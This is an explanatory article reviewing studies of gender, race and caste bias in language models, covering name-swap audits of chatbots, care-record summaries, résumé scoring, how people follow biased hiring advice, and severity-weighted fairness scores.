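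A judging model read two replies to the same prompt without knowing which user had received which. It decided whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would fit a harmful stereotype. Two replies can differ by chance, so the researchers calculated a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If a model gives career advice about nursing and engineering at random, the two shares are equal and the net rate is zero.

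On a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for all six models. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when users asked for a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race.

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 stereotyped pairs per million. ChatGPT had the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time, which would reduce the figure to about 150 per million if those chats were typical. Across hundreds of millions of users, that would be many replies, although no single user could notice the pattern.

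The low rate is reassuring, but it only covers the effect of a user's name. Women and men may also write differently and ask about different things, and replaying the same message under two names can't detect how a model responds to those differences. The judging model agreed well with human raters about gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less well about race (0.34 to 0.75). OpenAI tested its own products on private data, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. The researchers acknowledge that they can't determine how the differences in responses affect people.

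### The tested model and the product people use

Llama 3 and Gemma were about the same size and age and summarised the same notes, yet only one of them showed a gender gap. A finding about one model is therefore weak evidence about a council's software unless the council uses that model.

According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, Google made a related objection to Rickman's study, pointing out that he had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available. That is a fair reason not to apply his figures to the newer model, but the newer model isn't necessarily fairer, since the Gemma he tested showed larger gaps than the two older models from 2019.

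The same model can behave differently inside different products. ChatGPT can learn a user's name from its Memory feature, which stores facts from earlier chats, or from a profile that the user fills in. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o mini, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was about twice as high with Memory as with the profile. The stage of training made a larger difference, with four OpenAI models showing rates roughly 3 to 12 times those of the finished versions before reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards preferred answers. Testing a model with bare prompts may miss effects like these, so a buyer should test the complete product, including its instructions and settings.

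### From associations to shortlists

A model can have a strong stereotype that has no visible effect on its decisions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) measured stereotypes and decisions separately in four open models, using 14 Indian job descriptions.

To measure associations, the researchers asked the models to invent names for people in various occupations. Women's names made up less than 0.3% of the names for orthopaedic surgeons and more than 91% of those for obstetricians and gynaecologists. Surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects, made up 8% to 11% of the names, although these groups are about 29% of India's population.

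To measure effects, they changed only the name on each résumé and asked the models for a score from 0 to 100. They found no significant difference by caste in scores or shortlisting. They also tried 400 first names associated with five ethnic groups in the United States. Three models showed no significant differences between groups, but the fourth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, showed 29. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

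The effect of those seven points depends on how an employer uses the score. Roy and colleagues calculated the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, and for Nemotron it was 56. Both 78 and 85 are well above that, so both groups of surgeons would normally reach the shortlist. If the employer interviewed only applicants who scored at least 80, the typical Hispanic man would not get an interview.

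The shortlist decisions were also too insensitive to reveal much bias. When the researchers removed two of a job's required qualifications from a résumé, Nemotron did not shortlist it less often for any of the 14 jobs. Equal shortlisting rates are therefore weak evidence that this model treats names equally. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for the résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time.

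### A one-point gap near a cutoff

Suppose a model scores women one point lower than men with the same résumé. The employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 73. The model scores each résumé once, and repeated scores of the same résumé would follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance of reaching the shortlist is then:

| Application | Average score (man / woman) | Man's chance | Woman's chance | Difference |
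|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85 / 84 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.2 points |
| Borderline | 73.5 / 72.5 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 9.9 points |
| Weak | 60 / 59 | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.03 points |

The gap in scores is the same in every row, but it has a serious effect only on borderline applicants. If 1,000 women apply and 400 are strong, 50 borderline and 550 weak, about six of them miss the shortlist because of the bias, and five of those six are borderline.

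An audit that reports only the average would show a gap of one point out of 100, or a fall of 0.6 percentage points in women's shortlisting rate. Both figures look negligible, so researchers who know the employer's cutoff should also report the gap for cases close to it. An employer could reduce the harm by having people who haven't seen the scores read every application within a few points of the cutoff.

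### Whether people follow biased advice

A biased recommendation does less harm if the people who receive it ignore it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do, with 528 adults in the United States. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and one was clearly unqualified. The other four had similar qualifications. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others.

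Participants first chose without help and then with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set how strongly the recommendations favoured either group. They based the "moderate" bias on how three real language models had ranked similar résumés. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
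|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants followed moderately biased advice almost exactly and resisted extremely biased advice only slightly. Thinking the advice was poor gave them limited protection. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, extreme bias against White candidates still lowered the chance of choosing mostly White candidates by 44.6 percentage points.

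The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters would defer to a model's advice. The candidates were about equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate, and they had only four minutes and little else to go on. They were recruited online and had no stake in the outcome. The biases were also far larger than the gaps of a few hundredths of a point that recent audits of hiring have found. The results show that people follow heavily biased advice when candidates are close, but not what happens when a model's summary of a woman is slightly vaguer than its summary of a man.

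Wilson and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether people amplify or reduce a system's bias. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* cites a 2023 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which ChatGPT neither introduced nor worsened racial or gender bias when clinicians used it to assess written cases. Researchers therefore have to measure people's reliance on a system in the setting where it will be used.

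### Corrections after the first decision

Rickman expects a summary to have the most influence when a social worker or manager doesn't know the case, for example when deciding who should be seen first. A later home visit would reveal much of what the summary left out. He thinks this would reduce the effect of a biased summary, but that it would be optimistic to expect it to remove the effect entirely. Even if the visit corrects the summary completely, a woman whose needs were understated may have waited longer for it.

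In hiring, later steps can correct only some scoring errors. An interviewer may discover that a shortlisted man is weaker than his score suggested, but can't correct the score of a woman who missed the cutoff and was never interviewed. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

Training the reviewers may help, but the evidence is weak. Half of the participants in the résumé experiment took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This test, which employers often use in bias training, uses reaction times to measure how closely people connect concepts such as race and status. Participants who took it before choosing appeared to select candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between taking the test before and after was significant.

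### Weighting bias by severity

The same gap can do more damage in a hospital than in a film recommendation. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, built this into a single score for comparing models. They sorted nine uses of language models into three tiers:

| Tier | Weight | Uses | Data sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medicine, law, recruitment, mental health | 6 |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, recommendations, translation | 3 |
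| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots | 3 |

They chose the tiers by asking how easily someone could reverse the harm, how vulnerable the affected people are, and how quickly bias turns into harm. A model gets a fairness score from 0 to 1 on each of 12 data sets, and the overall score is:

HALF = 100 × (sum of weight × fairness score) ÷ (sum of weights)

The weights add up to 6 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 27. A model that scores 0.5 on the severe data sets and 0.8 on all the others gets 100 × (9 + 4.8 + 2.4) ÷ 27 = 60, whereas a plain average would give 65.

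This calculation assumes that a loss of 0.1 in fairness means the same thing on every data set, although one measures changes in hiring decisions and another measures overlap between lists of films. It also leaves out how many people use each application. The severe tier accounts for two thirds of the total partly because it has more data sets. One of these tests whether misleading hints lead a model to wrong answers on medical questions, which isn't bias against any group.

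In the scores that Mekky and colleagues list, the weights change the ranking of the eight models they tested only by swapping two pairs of neighbours. They say the weights change the ranking substantially, but they put GPT-4.1 second without weights, at 60.3. A plain average of its 12 listed scores is 48.6, which puts it fifth, the same place it has with the weights.

The tiers are open to dispute, as Mekky and colleagues acknowledge. They rate bias in news summaries as mild because readers can usually consult the original article, but social workers use summaries of care records because they lack the time to read the originals. The researchers allow for this by moving a use to a higher tier when the setting warrants it, so bias in a summary of a care record would probably count as severe. Severity therefore depends on who relies on the text and for what, which can't be determined from a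 general ranking of models.

### Overreading a result in either direction

In August 2025, The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (Murray, 2025) reported that tools used by more than half of England's councils were playing down women's health problems. Rickman had not tested any council's tool, but had found a gap in one of the two recent models he tried. He said only that unequal care "could" result "if" social workers relied on biased summaries, as quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. The headline relied on a significant difference as proof of the other premises.

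Llama 3's clean result is informative, but it does not show that the model is fair in general. The 95% confidence intervals for its two sentiment gaps, calculated from Rickman's estimates and t-values, exclude gaps as large as Gemma's. But they apply only to one version of the model, summarising short notes in English. In the study by Pauli and colleagues, Llama 3.3, a later model from the same family, wrote noticeably different persuasive messages for women and men.

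A statistical test can also miss sentences that are rare but damaging. BART described women as making "unwise" decisions 12 times and men 5 times. The difference was not significant, but Rickman points out that one such sentence could affect how a professional treats the woman it describes.

An experiment with social workers could test the missing steps. Each would read summaries of several records, some in the version about a woman and others in the version about a man, and decide how urgent each case was and how many hours of care to offer. Half the social workers would also see the full records, to test whether this corrects any difference in decisions between the two versions.

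A council doesn't have to wait for that experiment to act on what Rickman found. If two models summarise equally well but one describes women's needs more vaguely, the council loses little by choosing the other, even if nobody has shown that any woman received less care. But accusing a council of discriminating against women would require evidence about that council's software and decisions.
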